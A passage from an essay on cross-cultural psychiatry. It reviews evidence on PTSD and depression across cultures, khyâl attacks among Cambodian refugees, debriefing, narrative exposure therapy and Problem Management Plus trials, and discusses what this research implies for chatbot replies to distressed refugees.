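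In a 2014 article, *Why mental health matters to global health*, Patel answered four criticisms of the global mental health movement: that diagnoses without biological markers are invalid, that problems with social causes should not get biomedical treatment, that the movement helps drug companies expand, and that it is medical imperialism. The lack of biological markers is probably the least damaging criticism. Migraine has no blood test either, and patients still benefit from treatment. As for the drug companies, much of the movement's work has tested talking treatments delivered by lay people. In a trial in Goa that Patel led, 66 per cent of patients at public clinics with trained lay counsellors had recovered after six months, against 43 per cent at public clinics without them. At private clinics the counsellors made no difference.

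Such a result supports the treatment more than the diagnosis, because a patient, well-organised counsellor might help people with many different troubles. But the movement's moral argument does not depend on the diagnosis being exact. Patel, Benedetto Saraceno and Kleinman made that argument in a 2006 article, *Beyond Evidence*, which drew attention to people with mental illness whom families and institutions lock up, neglect or abuse. Kleinman, who had warned psychiatrists about their categories, evidently saw no contradiction in also condemning governments that leave the sick untreated.

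The two sides disagree partly because they have different groups of people in mind. Suppose that a programme treats a group in which a proportion *p* have a condition that the treatment helps. Each of them gains a benefit *B*, and each of the others suffers a harm *C*, such as stigma, lost time or a weakened faith in their own ways of coping. The programme does more good than harm if

$$pB > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

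If the benefit is four times the harm, *p* must exceed one in five. It may well be lower than that when a team offers counselling to everyone in a bombed town. It is probably far higher among people who come to a clinic after months without sleep. Summerfield wrote mainly about programmes for whole populations, and Patel mainly about patients.

Researchers have also looked for ways to check a diagnosis without delaying care. *Novel implementation research designs for scaling up global mental health care* recommends trials that test both whether a treatment works locally and how to deliver it widely. Many researchers now do a separate ethnographic study of each population first.

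### Which symptoms recur and which vary

*The Cross-Cultural Validity of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* (Hinton and Lewis-Fernández, 2011) concluded that PTSD is a real cluster of symptoms that follows trauma in very different societies, but that its expression varies substantially. The committee revising the DSM's section on trauma had commissioned the review, which searched literature published since 1994, found 1,480 articles, and kept those available in English.

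Several kinds of evidence support a shared cluster of PTSD symptoms across cultures. Worse trauma predicts worse PTSD among Algerians, Tibetans, Vietnamese refugees and many others. Hinton and Lewis-Fernández found that flashbacks, which some historians regarded as a product of twentieth-century Western culture, were common even in populations that had never heard of PTSD, such as Senegalese refugees. Researchers found re-experiencing and arousal (poor sleep, jumpiness, irritability) almost everywhere they looked.

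Avoidance and emotional numbing were much less consistent. Among abused Ju/'hoansi people of the Kalahari, nearly all had enough re-experiencing and arousal symptoms for a diagnosis, but only 35 per cent had the three avoidance or numbing symptoms that the DSM then required, and so counted as having PTSD. Yet 75 per cent avoided thinking or talking about what had happened to them. Requiring only one avoidance symptom could have roughly doubled the rate of PTSD.

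Hinton and Lewis-Fernández suggest that biology may drive re-experiencing and arousal more directly, while avoidance and numbing may depend more on how a culture teaches people to cope. In one study of Cambodians, avoidance was barely related to the amount of trauma, but in a large survey of four countries, Cambodians reported avoidance more than arousal. These conflicting findings may reflect the questions asked or the people sampled as much as the culture.

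Differences in overall PTSD rates between countries are hard to interpret. Surveys using the same interview found that 3.5 per cent of Americans had had PTSD in the past year, compared with 0.4 per cent of Japanese and practically none of the Yoruba speakers in a Nigerian survey. Most countries fell between 0.5 and 1 per cent. In samples surveyed after armed conflict, the rate was 37 per cent in Algeria and 15.8 per cent in Ethiopia. These gaps could reflect different experiences of violence or differences in how readily people answer yes to an interviewer.

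The meaning of an event also affects the harm it does. Tibetan refugees rated seeing religious symbols destroyed as more upsetting than imprisonment or torture. Many Rwandans suffered greatly because they could not find the bodies of their dead and perform the rites they owed them. Current hardship matters too. Among Darfuris in a refugee camp, worries about safety and basic needs were more closely associated with PTSD symptoms than past trauma was.

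Much of this research is open to Kleinman's original objection. *Expressions of psychological distress in Sierra Leone* cites a systematic review by Rasmussen and colleagues, who found that most studies of PTSD outside North America and Europe used preset symptom lists without checking whether the symptoms mattered locally or whether others were missing. Such studies can show that flashbacks occur in a place, but not whether people there consider them the main problem.

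Some researchers have instead tested the structure of PTSD with factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions whose answers rise and fall together. If PTSD is one condition with several parts, the answers should form the groups described in the manual. *The structure of post-traumatic stress disorder and complex post-traumatic stress disorder* tested this among West Papuan refugees. Intrusive memories, avoidance and arousal grouped together as one condition, as in the ICD, but the symptoms on the longer DSM-5 list did not. *Dimensional Structure and Cultural Invariance of DSM V Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* (Ibrahim, Catani and colleagues, 2019) studied 521 Iraqi and 993 Syrian displaced people in the Kurdistan Region of Iraq, and found that other groupings fitted their answers better than the DSM-5 one.

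Neither result proves that PTSD takes a special form outside the West, because researchers have also used American data to propose replacements for the DSM-5 symptom grouping. *Posttraumatic stress disorder factor structure in hurricane‐affected Puerto Ricans* (Hidalgo, Burt and colleagues, 2025) compares the structure of a standard PTSD questionnaire in Puerto Ricans and non-Latiné White people. The question of cultural fit therefore arises between groups of American citizens as well as between countries.

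### Starting from local words

Researchers can avoid preset symptom lists by first asking people what is wrong. The public health researcher Paul Bolton did this in Rwanda some years after the 1994 genocide. He asked villagers to list the problems the genocide had caused, interviewed people considered knowledgeable, and had them group related symptoms.

The villagers named the symptoms of both PTSD and depression without prompting, along with others that appear in neither diagnosis, but they grouped them differently. They sorted the PTSD symptoms and some of the depression symptoms into one pile, *guhahamuka*, and the remaining depression symptoms into another, *agahinda gakabije*, a kind of deep grief. Bolton and two colleagues then adapted a depression questionnaire to the local terms and interviewed 368 adults in a rural area. They found that 15.5 per cent met the main criteria for major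 depression, and that depression symptoms were associated with difficulty carrying out everyday tasks.

Bolton's work answers Kleinman's objection about as well as a small study could, because he looked for the concepts before counting cases. It also shows how much a count can leave out. A related Rwandan condition is called *ihahamuka*, meaning "lungs without breath", and its main symptom is sudden shortness of breath, which is not in the DSM's list of PTSD symptoms.

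The largest review of similar evidence for depression, by Emily Haroz and colleagues in 2017, covered 138 studies in which people from 77 nationalities or ethnic groups described depression in their own terms. Sadness, tiredness and poor sleep came up across the world. So did loneliness, crying, anger and general pain, which the DSM does not count towards a diagnosis. People seldom mentioned poor concentration or slowed movement, which are DSM criteria. *Tension and Other Idioms of Distress Among Slum Dwelling Young Men*, a study from Bangladesh, likewise starts from the premise that some features of distress are shared across cultures and others vary locally.

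Local terms for distress can be recent and shaped by psychiatry. *Trauma and mental health of medics in eastern Myanmar's conflict zones* records Karen expressions for anxiety ("liver is hot, heart is red") and depression ("the heart falls down"), but the interviewees more often used Burmese terms that translate Western concepts, such as "mind injury" for trauma.

In 2014, Brandon Kohrt and colleagues combined the results of 45 studies, with 18,782 participants, to examine how closely such local concepts match psychiatric diagnoses. People who had a local form of distress had 5.39 times the odds of general psychological distress compared with people who did not. If 10 per cent of people without the local condition were distressed, about 37 per cent of those with it would be.

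When PTSD, depression and anxiety were analysed separately, the studies' results varied too much for an average to mean much. Study quality was also poor, with 27 per cent rated medium and none higher. The better studies found weaker links between local concepts and diagnoses. A local term therefore seems to be a good sign that someone is suffering but an unreliable guide to which diagnosis, if any, a psychiatrist would give.

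### Khyâl attacks

Cambodian refugees in the United States are the best-studied example of people with both a local syndrome and PTSD. The Khmer Rouge regime killed about two million Cambodians in the late 1970s and starved many more. *Parental Loss and Mental Health in Post-Khmer-Rouge Cambodia* cites a survey of survivors in Long Beach, California, in which 99 per cent reported starvation under the regime, 90 per cent reported the murder of a relative or friend, 62 per cent had PTSD and 51 per cent had depression.

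Many of these refugees would describe their trouble as *khyâl*, or wind. *Khyâl attacks* (Hinton and Joshi, 2014) describes it as a key way Cambodian refugees make sense of the bodily symptoms of distress. In the theory Thornton describes in *Cross-cultural psychiatry and validity in DSM-5*, khyâl normally flows alongside the blood and leaves through the skin. Worry, fright or simply standing up can make it surge towards the head, where it may cause dizziness, ringing in the ears and fatal fainting. Cambodians in the United States told Graham and Chitnarong about a form called mute wind, which makes people collapse, unable to speak, and can kill them. These informants thought that Americans called it a stroke or a heart attack.

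An attack might begin when a woman gets up quickly from a chair and her blood pressure dips enough to make her slightly dizzy. Many people wouldn't notice, but she takes the dizziness as a sign that khyâl (wind) is rising. Her fear makes her heart pound and her breathing quicken, which she takes as more evidence of khyâl. The dizziness also brings back memories of the rice fields, where she worked while starving and saw others collapse. These memories add to her fear, which brings on more symptoms.

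Hinton and Otto (2006), in *Symptom Presentation and Symptom Meaning Among Traumatized Cambodian Refugees*, describe how refugees interpret bodily sensations catastrophically and associate them with memories of trauma, and consider what this means for a form of CBT focused on the body. There is also some physiological evidence. When researchers had Cambodian refugees stand up from sitting, some had flashbacks, and these flashbacks were strongly associated with PTSD. Hinton and Lewis-Fernández point out, however, that this finding rests on a single study.

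If this woman filled in the PTSD Checklist, a standard questionnaire based on the DSM's criteria, she would probably report nightmares, unwanted memories, poor sleep and jumpiness. She might well qualify for the diagnosis, which would be correct but incomplete. The checklist has no question about a sore neck, ringing ears or the fear that a rising wind will kill her. It does have one about bodily reactions to reminders of the trauma, but she could honestly answer no because she does not think of getting out of a chair as a reminder. A clinician who saw only her score would know that she was traumatised but not what frightens her several times a day.

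The checklist can also give a symptom the wrong weight. Many Cambodians take a nightmare to mean that a dead relative is trapped in a kind of purgatory, or that a spirit is attacking the dreamer. In one study of Cambodian refugees, the odds of PTSD were 126 times as high among those who had a nightmare in the past month as among those who did not. Some association is expected because nightmares are a symptom of PTSD, but one this large suggests that the dreams themselves may be causing harm.

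*The Cambodian Somatic Symptom and Syndrome Inventory (CSSI)* (Hinton, 2019) presents a list of bodily symptoms and local syndromes meant to supplement the PTSD Checklist, not replace it. Hinton and colleagues drew up the list after long ethnographic and clinical work with Cambodians, and a trained Khmer speaker reads the questions aloud. The bodily items and the syndrome items each form a highly consistent scale (0.91 and 0.88, where 1 is the maximum). Those figures come from patients at a psychiatric clinic, and consistency alone can't show that the inventory measures anything separate from PTSD.

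Knowing about khyâl also matters for ordinary medical care. Families treat it by coining, which means rubbing ointment on the skin and dragging the edge of a coin along it. This leaves long red marks that doctors elsewhere have mistaken for signs of a beating.

### How DSM-5 and ICD-11 responded

The DSM-5 committee took some of Hinton and Lewis-Fernández's advice in its 2013 manual. Previously, only nightmares about the traumatic event counted. Under DSM-5, nightmares that share the event's feeling, such as a sense of threat, also count. Hinton and Lewis-Fernández had proposed two new examples for the criterion on lasting negative beliefs, "I've lost my soul forever" and "my whole nervous system is permanently ruined". The committee included only the one about the nervous system.

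DSM-5 added no bodily symptoms to the PTSD criteria, since the two reviewers themselves thought the evidence was too weak. It did require avoidance for a diagnosis, although they had warned that this might produce artificially low rates in some cultures. An appendix describes nine cultural concepts of distress, including khyâl attacks, dhat and kufungisisa, and the manual contains a guide to interviewing patients about how they understand their problem.

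WHO instead shortened the PTSD diagnosis, and ICD-11 keeps only re-experiencing, avoidance and a sense of threat. Problems with self-worth, relationships and control of emotion belong to a separate diagnosis, complex PTSD. Among the West Papuan refugees, these problems did not form a single condition with the other symptoms. Gureje, Lewis-Fernandez and colleagues (2020), in *Cultural considerations in the classification of mental disorders*, explain why and how WHO took account of culture in ICD-11.

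Psychiatrists who share a culture and training can disagree about who has PTSD because they use different diagnostic manuals. In *DSM-5 and ICD-11 definitions of posttraumatic stress disorder*, Stein, McLaughlin and colleagues (2014) applied the current and previous DSM and ICD definitions to survey data from 13 countries. Only about a third of the people who met any of the four definitions met all of them.

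The 2022 revision of DSM-5 reopened the argument by adding prolonged grief disorder, which requires that the grief clearly exceed what the person's culture or religion expects. *On the concept, taxonomy, and transculturality of disordered grief* objects that this safeguard assumes the disorder exists outside the dozen or so countries where researchers have studied it. The safeguard also leaves clinicians to judge what counts as excessive mourning in cultures that may be entirely unfamiliar to them. This is the same category fallacy that Kleinman named almost half a century earlier.

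### The positions that survive

Researchers now commonly hold that PTSD and depression have a universal core whose expression varies across cultures. Few still argue that the conditions are identical everywhere and that local names are merely mistaken labels. In the more common view, khyâl attacks and panic attacks involve the same bodily alarm, which people explain differently depending on their culture. The case for a universal core is strongest for PTSD, because re-experiencing and arousal recur so regularly across cultures. It is weaker for depression, because the symptoms people volunteer only partly match the official ones.

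Cultural beliefs about symptoms, which the division into core and surface treats as surface, can themselves cause symptoms. A woman who did not believe in rising wind would probably have felt a moment's dizziness and sat down again. Some researchers therefore hold that people share the basic reactions of fear and grief, but that their beliefs about those reactions determine which symptoms grow and how long they last. This view fits the khyâl evidence better than a simple division into core and surface. It also gives clinicians a reason to ask about beliefs, since changing them may change the illness.

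Thornton raises a philosophical difficulty for all such compromises. The theory of khyâl contradicts modern physiology, so a manual cannot present both as true, and the entry on khyâl seems to record another culture's error. This is a problem for anyone who wants every entry in DSM-5 to have equal standing, but less so for a clinician, who can accept that the attacks are real and have a recognisable pattern without accepting that wind causes them. Similarly, doctors kept using the word malaria, Italian for "bad air", after they had found the parasite.

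Local names can also be useful in treatment. *Still Standing Inside*, a study of a Namibian idiom of distress, cites work in Nepal, where many people associate trauma with bad karma and therefore personal fault. Using the local idiom alongside an explanation of PTSD reduced stigma for patients there. Cork, Kaiser and White (2019), in *The integration of idioms of distress into mental health assessments and interventions*, found 29 papers in which researchers had built local idioms into questionnaires or treatments.

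The most radical position is that some syndromes are different conditions with no meaningful shared core. One candidate is *baksbat*, or "broken courage", which the psychiatrist Sotheara Chhim, a survivor of the Khmer Rouge, described among Cambodians. *Cultural Scripts of Traumatic Stress* lists its features as extreme fearfulness, exhaustion, passivity and a feeling that the soul has left the body or is about to. These overlap with PTSD, depression and dissociation, which could mean either that baksbat is one name for three familiar disorders or that psychiatrists have divided a single disorder into three. To decide between these interpretations, researchers would have to follow Cambodians with baksbat and Cambodians with PTSD alone, and see whether they recover at different rates or respond to different help.

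## Does talking about feelings help everyone?

Whatever name people give their suffering, a chatbot's typical reply rests on the ideas that putting feelings into words helps and that the trouble lies mainly inside the person, who can learn to manage it. Researchers have tested both ideas, though not with chatbots, in studies of students in laboratories, survivors of accidents and assaults in rich countries, and refugees in programmes run by human helpers.

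### Asking for support

The psychologists Heejung Kim, David Sherman and Shelley Taylor distinguish explicit from implicit social support. Explicit support means asking people for advice, practical help or comfort with a problem. Implicit support is the comfort of being with people one is close to, or thinking of them, without discussing the problem. A student who has failed an exam might seek explicit support by phoning her sister to talk about it, or implicit support by going home and cooking dinner with her without mentioning the exam.

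*Cultural Differences in the Impact of Social Support* (Taylor, Welch and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment with 81 undergraduates, 41 Asian or Asian American and 40 European American. A third of the students wrote a letter asking someone close to them for advice and support, a third wrote about a group they felt close to, and the rest recommended places to see on campus. All of them then counted backwards from 2,083 by 13s while an experimenter urged them to go faster, and gave a speech on why they would make a good administrative assistant. The researchers asked the students how distressed they felt before and after these tasks, and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their saliva.

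Among the Asian and Asian American students, the letter writers ended up most distressed. On a scale where zero was the average change for all students, they scored 0.63, against −0.28 for those who wrote about a group they were close to and −0.19 for those who wrote about the campus. Their cortisol also rose more. Among the European Americans, the letter writers were the least distressed, at −0.44, but the differences in distress could easily have been due to chance. European Americans' cortisol rose most when they had written about their group.

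Taylor and her co-workers concluded that Asian Americans benefit more from implicit support and European Americans from explicit support, but neither kind did significantly better than describing the campus in either cultural group. Their data better support a narrower claim, that an unfamiliar kind of support can make stress worse. Even that is tentative, because each condition had about 13 students and several differences were of borderline statistical significance. Nobody answered the students' letters, so they asked for help without receiving any.

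*Culture and Social Support* (Kim, Sherman and Taylor, 2008) also describes a study in which Korean and European American students kept an online diary for a week. The Koreans were more satisfied on days when they had been in touch with more people, whether or not they had talked about that day's worst problem. Among the Americans, only talking about the problem was linked to greater satisfaction. The Koreans were also more satisfied when they talked about the problem, but they felt more regret and shame.

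The researchers tested three explanations for why Asian Americans ask for less support. Asian Americans might receive help without asking, believe that people should solve their own problems, or worry about what asking would do to their relationships. Only the worry about relationships explained the difference between the groups. In another experiment, one member of a couple prepared a speech while the other worked on a puzzle, and a hidden camera recorded them. Asian Americans asked their partners for more help when the partner's puzzle was easy than when it was hard, while European Americans asked equally often in both cases.

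This explanation could count in favour of chatbots, which have no worries of their own and no relatives to tell. A woman who would never trouble her sister with her fears might type them to a chatbot. But Asian American students who watched a video of a stressed young woman thought less of her when she asked for support, and people who judge others this way may judge themselves too. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

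Most of the Asian participants in this research had Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Vietnamese backgrounds, and most of their problems were student problems. Kim and colleagues say that Latin American and Middle Eastern cultures need their own studies. Researchers call Koreans, Syrians and Sudanese all "collectivist", but this does not mean that Syrians or Sudanese behave like Koreans.

### Holding feelings back

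Western therapists have generally regarded hiding one's emotions, which psychologists call expressive suppression, as unhealthy. *Emotion regulation and culture* (Butler, Lee and Gross, 2007) examined whether its effects depend on a person's values by asking American women about their values and how often they hid their feelings. Among women who held only European values, those who habitually suppressed their emotions also reported more negative emotion. This link did not appear among women who held both European and Asian values, although they reported more negative emotion overall, according to the textbook chapter *Emotion Regulation*.

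In the second part, pairs of women watched upsetting film clips, and the researchers told some of them to hide their reactions. Women with European values who hid their reactions looked unresponsive about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for those with mixed values and 2 per cent for women not told to do so. Their partners also found them more hostile and withdrawn. Hiding reactions therefore made both groups much less responsive, and values accounted for a fairly small part of the change. A chatbot in a typed conversation can't see the user's expression or take offence at it, so these social harms would not arise.

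In a later study, *Does expressing your emotions raise or lower your blood pressure?*, the same team, Butler, Lee and Gross, measured the blood pressure of pairs of Asian American women and pairs of European American women as they discussed a distressing film. More expressive women tended to have lower blood pressure if they were European American and higher blood pressure if they were Asian American.

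Results are less consistent across larger collections of studies. *Exploring Cultural Influences in the Associations Between Emotion Regulation and Mental Health* (Qiu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 studies that compared East Asian and Western participants. Most of the studies that compared how often people suppress their emotions found no cultural difference, and two found that Koreans expressed theirs more than Americans did. Of the 18 studies that examined whether suppression is linked to poor mental health, seven found the link in both cultures, while eight found it weaker or missing among East Asians. One study found that people who told others about their distress had less depression and more life satisfaction in both Taiwan and the United States.

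Forty-six of the 54 studies measured people only once, so they can't show whether hiding feelings makes people depressed or depressed people hide their feelings. Only 40 per cent of the studies checked that the questionnaires worked the same way in both cultures, so Kleinman's objection could apply to the rest. The evidence is enough to reject the rule that everyone should express their feelings, but not to support a rule that Asian users should not.

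### Recounting a trauma soon afterwards

Psychological debriefing is a much larger intervention than encouraging someone to talk about a bad day. Organisations began offering it in the 1980s to people who had just lived through a traumatic event. A helper met them once, usually within days, and led them through the facts, their thoughts and their emotional reactions. The helper then explained that such reactions were normal and discussed what to do next. Some British police forces, and banks in Britain and Australia, made it compulsory. One version's eight stages included "labelling", "ventilation" and "validation", words that would also describe much of a chatbot's reply.

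*Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002) reviewed 15 trials from Britain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Australia and the United States. A single debriefing session did not prevent PTSD or reduce distress, and people in the debriefing groups were more likely to drop out. In one trial, people who had received debriefing had 2.51 times the odds of PTSD 13 months later. At that ratio, if 10 per cent of people without debriefing had PTSD, about 22 per cent of those with it would.

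The two debriefing trials with the longest follow-up both suggested harm. One traced 61 accident survivors after three years. Debriefing made no difference to those who had been mildly distressed at the start, but those who had been highly distressed were worse off if they had received it. Both trials had lost many participants by follow-up, and in the other trial, which followed people for 13 months, the losses differed between the groups, so the size of the harm is uncertain. If the pattern is real, the people at risk are also those most likely to write to a chatbot late at night.

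Natural recovery explains why so many people believed debriefing worked. *Single session debriefing after psychological trauma* (2002), a *Lancet* meta-analysis of seven studies, measured changes in symptoms. PTSD symptoms fell by 0.47 standard deviations among people who received nothing and by 0.13 among those who received the standard form of debriefing. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, but a counsellor who saw only the debriefed group would have noticed some improvement and could easily have credited the session.

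Some evidence supports debriefing. *Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a meta-analysis of debriefing after traumatic events at work, includes four controlled studies with a positive effect and one with a negative effect, but it found no consistent benefit overall. In one trial that Rose and her co-authors reviewed, people who were debriefed within ten hours did far better than people who waited more than two days. That trial had no group without debriefing, so the difference could mean that early debriefing helped or that late debriefing did harm.

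The evidence does not support treating everyone, even with repeated sessions. In *Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder*, Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues (2019) found some benefits, but the trials were too prone to bias for them to recommend such programmes for everyone exposed to a trauma. Bandelow's (2026) review, *Treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder (PTSD)*, strongly recommends against debriefing.

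None of these trials took place in a camp or a poor country. Unlike a debriefer, a chatbot also lets the user decide what to bring up, and someone who wants to describe an attack is in a different position from someone sent to a session by their employer. The trials are most relevant to chatbots that prompt for more, with questions such as "Can you tell me what happened?" and "How did that make you feel?"

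### Narrative exposure therapy

Talking about what happened to them can help some survivors, and the best-supported psychological treatments for PTSD have patients do so in detail. According to *Psychological interventions for refugees with depression* (Uhr, Pawils and colleagues, 2025), several meta-analyses have found trauma-focused therapy effective against PTSD in refugees, and it sometimes relieves their depression too.

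Narrative exposure therapy is designed for survivors of war and repeated violence. The patient first lays out a rope on the floor to represent their life, with flowers for good events and stones for bad ones. Over the following sessions they tell their life story from birth onwards. When they reach a stone, the therapist slows them down, asks what they saw, heard, felt and thought, and keeps them focused on the memory until the fear subsides. The therapist writes the account down and reads it back at the next session. At the end the patient receives the whole document, which some have used as testimony. This partly answers Summerfield's complaint that trauma programmes turn a moral catastrophe into a technical problem, since the patient leaves with a record of who did what to them.

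Frank Neuner and his colleagues tested narrative exposure therapy in 2004 with 43 Sudanese refugees with PTSD in a Ugandan settlement. One year later, 29 per cent of those who had received the therapy still had PTSD, compared with 79 per cent of those who had received supportive counselling and 80 per cent of those who had only received information about PTSD. Supportive counselling is the closest thing in this research to what a chatbot offers.

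In a second trial in Uganda, published in 2008, the same group studied 277 Rwandan and Somali refugees and trained other refugees as counsellors. Nine months later, 70 per cent of those who had narrative exposure no longer had PTSD, compared with 65 per cent of those who had more flexible trauma counselling and 37 per cent of those the researchers had only monitored. The method may therefore matter less than a trained person's sustained attention to the trauma. Neuner helped to develop the therapy and the first trial was very small, so both results may overstate its benefits.

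Bandelow estimates that CBT for PTSD, including narrative exposure, has a benefit of 0.64 standard deviations over active comparisons such as supportive talk. The estimate falls to 0.35 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successful trials. Both figures come from patients in general, not refugees.

The therapy differs from debriefing in several ways that could explain its better results. Patients start it only if they have PTSD, months or years after the event, when many others have already recovered on their own. They return to the same memories over several sessions, and the therapist does not let them stop at the worst moment. A chatbot controls none of this, and the user can close the window halfway through a memory without anyone noticing.

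### Past violence and present hardship

Therapists who treat traumatic memories assume that those memories cause the distress. In 2010 the psychologists Kenneth Miller and Andrew Rasmussen argued that researchers had blamed war for much distress that came from "daily stressors" afterwards, meaning continuing hardships such as poverty, overcrowded housing, isolation and violence at home. War produces many of these hardships, so people who saw the most violence often also live in the worst conditions.

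The argument has a simple mathematical form. Suppose that each violent event a person lived through raises their daily hardship by $a$ points, that each point of hardship raises their distress by $b$, and that the event also raises distress directly by $c'$. The total effect of each event is then

$$c = c' + ab$$

If $a$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0.4 and $c'$ is 0.1, the total effect is 0.3, and two-thirds of it passes through hardship. A researcher who asked only about war and distress would attribute the whole 0.3 to memories of the war. Miller and Rasmussen recommended that agencies first reduce daily stressors and then offer specialised treatment to people whose distress persisted.

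Neuner replied the same year that surveys taken at one point in time can't show that hardship causes distress. A man with PTSD may lose his job because he cannot concentrate, quarrel with his wife because he is irritable, and rate a leaking roof as worse than a neighbour with the same leak does. Survey data would then show a link between hardship and distress even if hardship had caused none of the distress. Neuner also noted that there was no evidence that better living conditions cure PTSD, whereas patients had recovered through therapy while still living in camps. On this view, dealing with hardship first would delay a treatment that works.

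Later evidence suggests that each side is partly right and that the answer depends on the symptom. In a 2015 study of 363 young people in Sierra Leone, Elizabeth Newnham and colleagues found that war exposure was linked to PTSD symptoms, and that daily hardship explained a significant part of the link. Any link between war exposure and depression was indirect, through hardship. Similarly, in Miller's earlier survey in Kabul, daily stressors predicted every outcome except PTSD better than war experiences did. Both studies are open to Neuner's objection about the direction of cause.

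An experiment reported in 2020 avoids that objection. The economists Johannes Haushofer, Robert Mudida and Jeremy Shapiro studied 5,756 people in rural Kenya who received a large cash transfer, a five-week psychological programme, both, or neither. A year later, people who had received cash were better off and had greater psychological wellbeing. The programme alone had no measurable effect on either, and adding it to the cash made little difference. The participants were villagers, not refugees, and the researchers had not selected them for distress, so the trial provides little evidence about treating PTSD. It does show that relieving hardship can improve how people feel.

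### Problem Management Plus

The programme in Kenya was Problem Management Plus (PM+), which WHO developed for places with few specialists. Over five sessions, trained lay helpers teach four skills: slow breathing, solving practical problems step by step, returning to activities that low mood has interrupted, and strengthening social support. Participants identify which of their problems they can influence and work on one of those. PM+ requires no diagnosis and doesn't ask people to recount what happened to them, so it seems well suited to people for whom disclosure is harmful.

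Earlier trials in Pakistan, Kenya and Nepal had found that Problem Management Plus (PM+) reduced distress. In *Effectiveness of group problem management plus in distressed Syrian refugees in Türkiye*, Acarturk, Kurt and colleagues (2024) tested a group version, adapted for Syrians, in a suburb of Istanbul. They recruited 368 distressed Syrian adults who had trouble with daily life and had left home eight years earlier on average. Half attended weekly two-hour sessions in single-sex groups of eight to ten. The facilitators were Arabic speakers, mostly university students, with eight days of training. All participants received leaflets about free mental health services in Arabic.

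Three months after the programme ended, the effect sizes were 0.02 for depression and 0.06 for anxiety, both negligible. The programme had no effect on PTSD symptoms or on the problems that participants had named as their own. About 28 per cent of the PM+ group had clearly improved and 27 per cent had clearly worsened, compared with 25 per cent and 22 per cent of the others. Daily functioning improved slightly (0.21), but this gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, trauma and current hardship.

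One week after the programme, the 233 people who probably had depression or an anxiety disorder at the start did benefit, by about 0.3 standard deviations. By three months that benefit had gone as well.

Acarturk and her co-authors suggest that Syrians in Türkiye faced problems no individual could manage. Their temporary protection status gives them access to schools and clinics but no assurance about the future, and 84 per cent said they did not have enough money for food, rent or clothes. The explanation is plausible, since a person sorting such problems would have to class many of them as beyond their influence. But it can't be the full explanation, because the same programme reduced depression among Syrians in Azraq camp in Jordan, who have no permanent status either. The COVID-19 pandemic also began after the Istanbul participants had joined the trial, and may have hidden a small benefit.

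The researchers suggest teaching people in such conditions ways to live with feelings about things that will not change. They also point to a small trial in Austria in which Afghan refugees received PM+ with an extra session on anger or on confidence in their own abilities. The refugees' anxiety, depression and distress about current hardship all fell. The researchers also mention help with housing and cash, which would address the hardship directly.

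### Replying to someone without papers

Take an invented man from Aleppo who works in an Istanbul sewing workshop without papers. At two in the morning he writes to a generative chatbot:

> The police are checking papers on the main road again. I sleep in my clothes. Last year I saw them take my cousin.

A chatbot that asks him to describe the day his cousin was arrested would be doing what debriefers did, with less training and no follow-up. If he describes it himself, the evidence gives no reason to stop him. The chatbot could acknowledge what he has said and let him decide what to do next. It does need to ask about his safety tonight, including whether he is hurt or has somewhere to go, which doesn't require him to relive the arrest.

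The experiments on support and suppression are mostly evidence against insisting that he name his feelings. He may prefer to talk about the police checks, his work or football, and his nationality is a poor guide to what he wants to talk about.

A man who might have to leave quickly could be sleeping in his clothes because of PTSD, but it is also a sensible precaution. Therapists normally help patients learn that the danger is over. He is still in danger, so "you are safe now" would be false, and advice to question his fear could make him less careful. Slow breathing might still help him sleep, provided the chatbot presents it as a way to rest and doesn't suggest that his fear is the problem.

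An asylum seeker who has nightmares about an arrest for months may need trauma-focused therapy. Insecure immigration status alone is not a reason to withhold it, since researchers have tested narrative exposure therapy with asylum seekers who were still waiting for a decision. A chatbot can tell him that the treatment exists and what it involves, but none of the trials supports letting the chatbot conduct it.

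The research on daily stressors suggests that his legal position deserves at least as much attention as his anxiety. He may not know whether he can still register, or which organisations will advise him without reporting him. No one has tested whether PM+ would help him with such problems, because the Istanbul trial admitted only Syrians who had temporary protection.

The trial gives reason to doubt the way chatbots usually end a reply, with a list of telephone numbers. Participants received leaflets in Arabic about free services, but three months later both groups were still using hardly any services. A list of numbers is unlikely to do more for a man who is afraid to walk down the main road. He would first need to know whether staff at an office will ask to see his papers at the door, and whether he can speak to someone there by phone.

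## Do psychological treatments work better when adapted to a culture?

The Istanbul team adapted Problem Management Plus for Syrians before testing it, but three months after the programme ended, it had made almost no difference. The trial can't show whether the adaptation helped, because nobody in it received the original version. Most trials of adapted treatments also lack this comparison, and they tested human therapists, lay counsellors, self-help books and prewritten online programmes, not generative chatbots.

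### Bernal's eight domains

In 1995 the psychologist Guillermo Bernal and two colleagues published a framework for adapting treatments, developed through their work with Latino clients. They named it after ecological validity, meaning the fit between a treatment's assumptions and the world its clients live in. Bernal and Jeannette Rosselló then used it to adapt depression treatments for Puerto Rican teenagers. Researchers still work through the framework's eight domains. *Meaning-centered psychotherapy for Chinese caregivers of patients with advanced cancer*, for example, uses it to adapt a therapy for Chinese people looking after seriously ill relatives.

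One example is behavioural activation, a CBT exercise in which a depressed person plans enjoyable activities and notes how each one affects their mood. A workbook might explain that low mood makes people do less, which lowers their mood further, so the reader should do something pleasant this week, such as going to the cinema. The table applies the eight domains to this exercise for an invented reader, a Syrian widow who cleans houses in Lebanon.

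| Domain | What the adapter checks | A possible change for the widow |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Whether the translation sounds natural | Use everyday Syrian Arabic, not formal written Arabic |
| Persons | How likeness or difference between helper and client affects their relationship | Have another Syrian woman introduce the exercise |
| Metaphors | Whether sayings and stories are familiar | Replace "recharge your batteries" with a proverb she knows |
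| Content | Whether the material fits the client's values and customs | Suggest coffee with a neighbour, not the cinema |
| Concepts | Whether the theory behind the exercise makes sense to the client | Describe her trouble as exhaustion from worry, not as inactivity |
| Goals | Whether the aims fit values the client holds | Aim for patience with her children, not personal enjoyment |
| Methods | Whether the procedure suits the client | Talk the plan through, with no written homework |
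| Context | What the client's social, economic and political situation allows | Choose activities that are free and don't involve passing a checkpoint |

### Surface and deep adaptation

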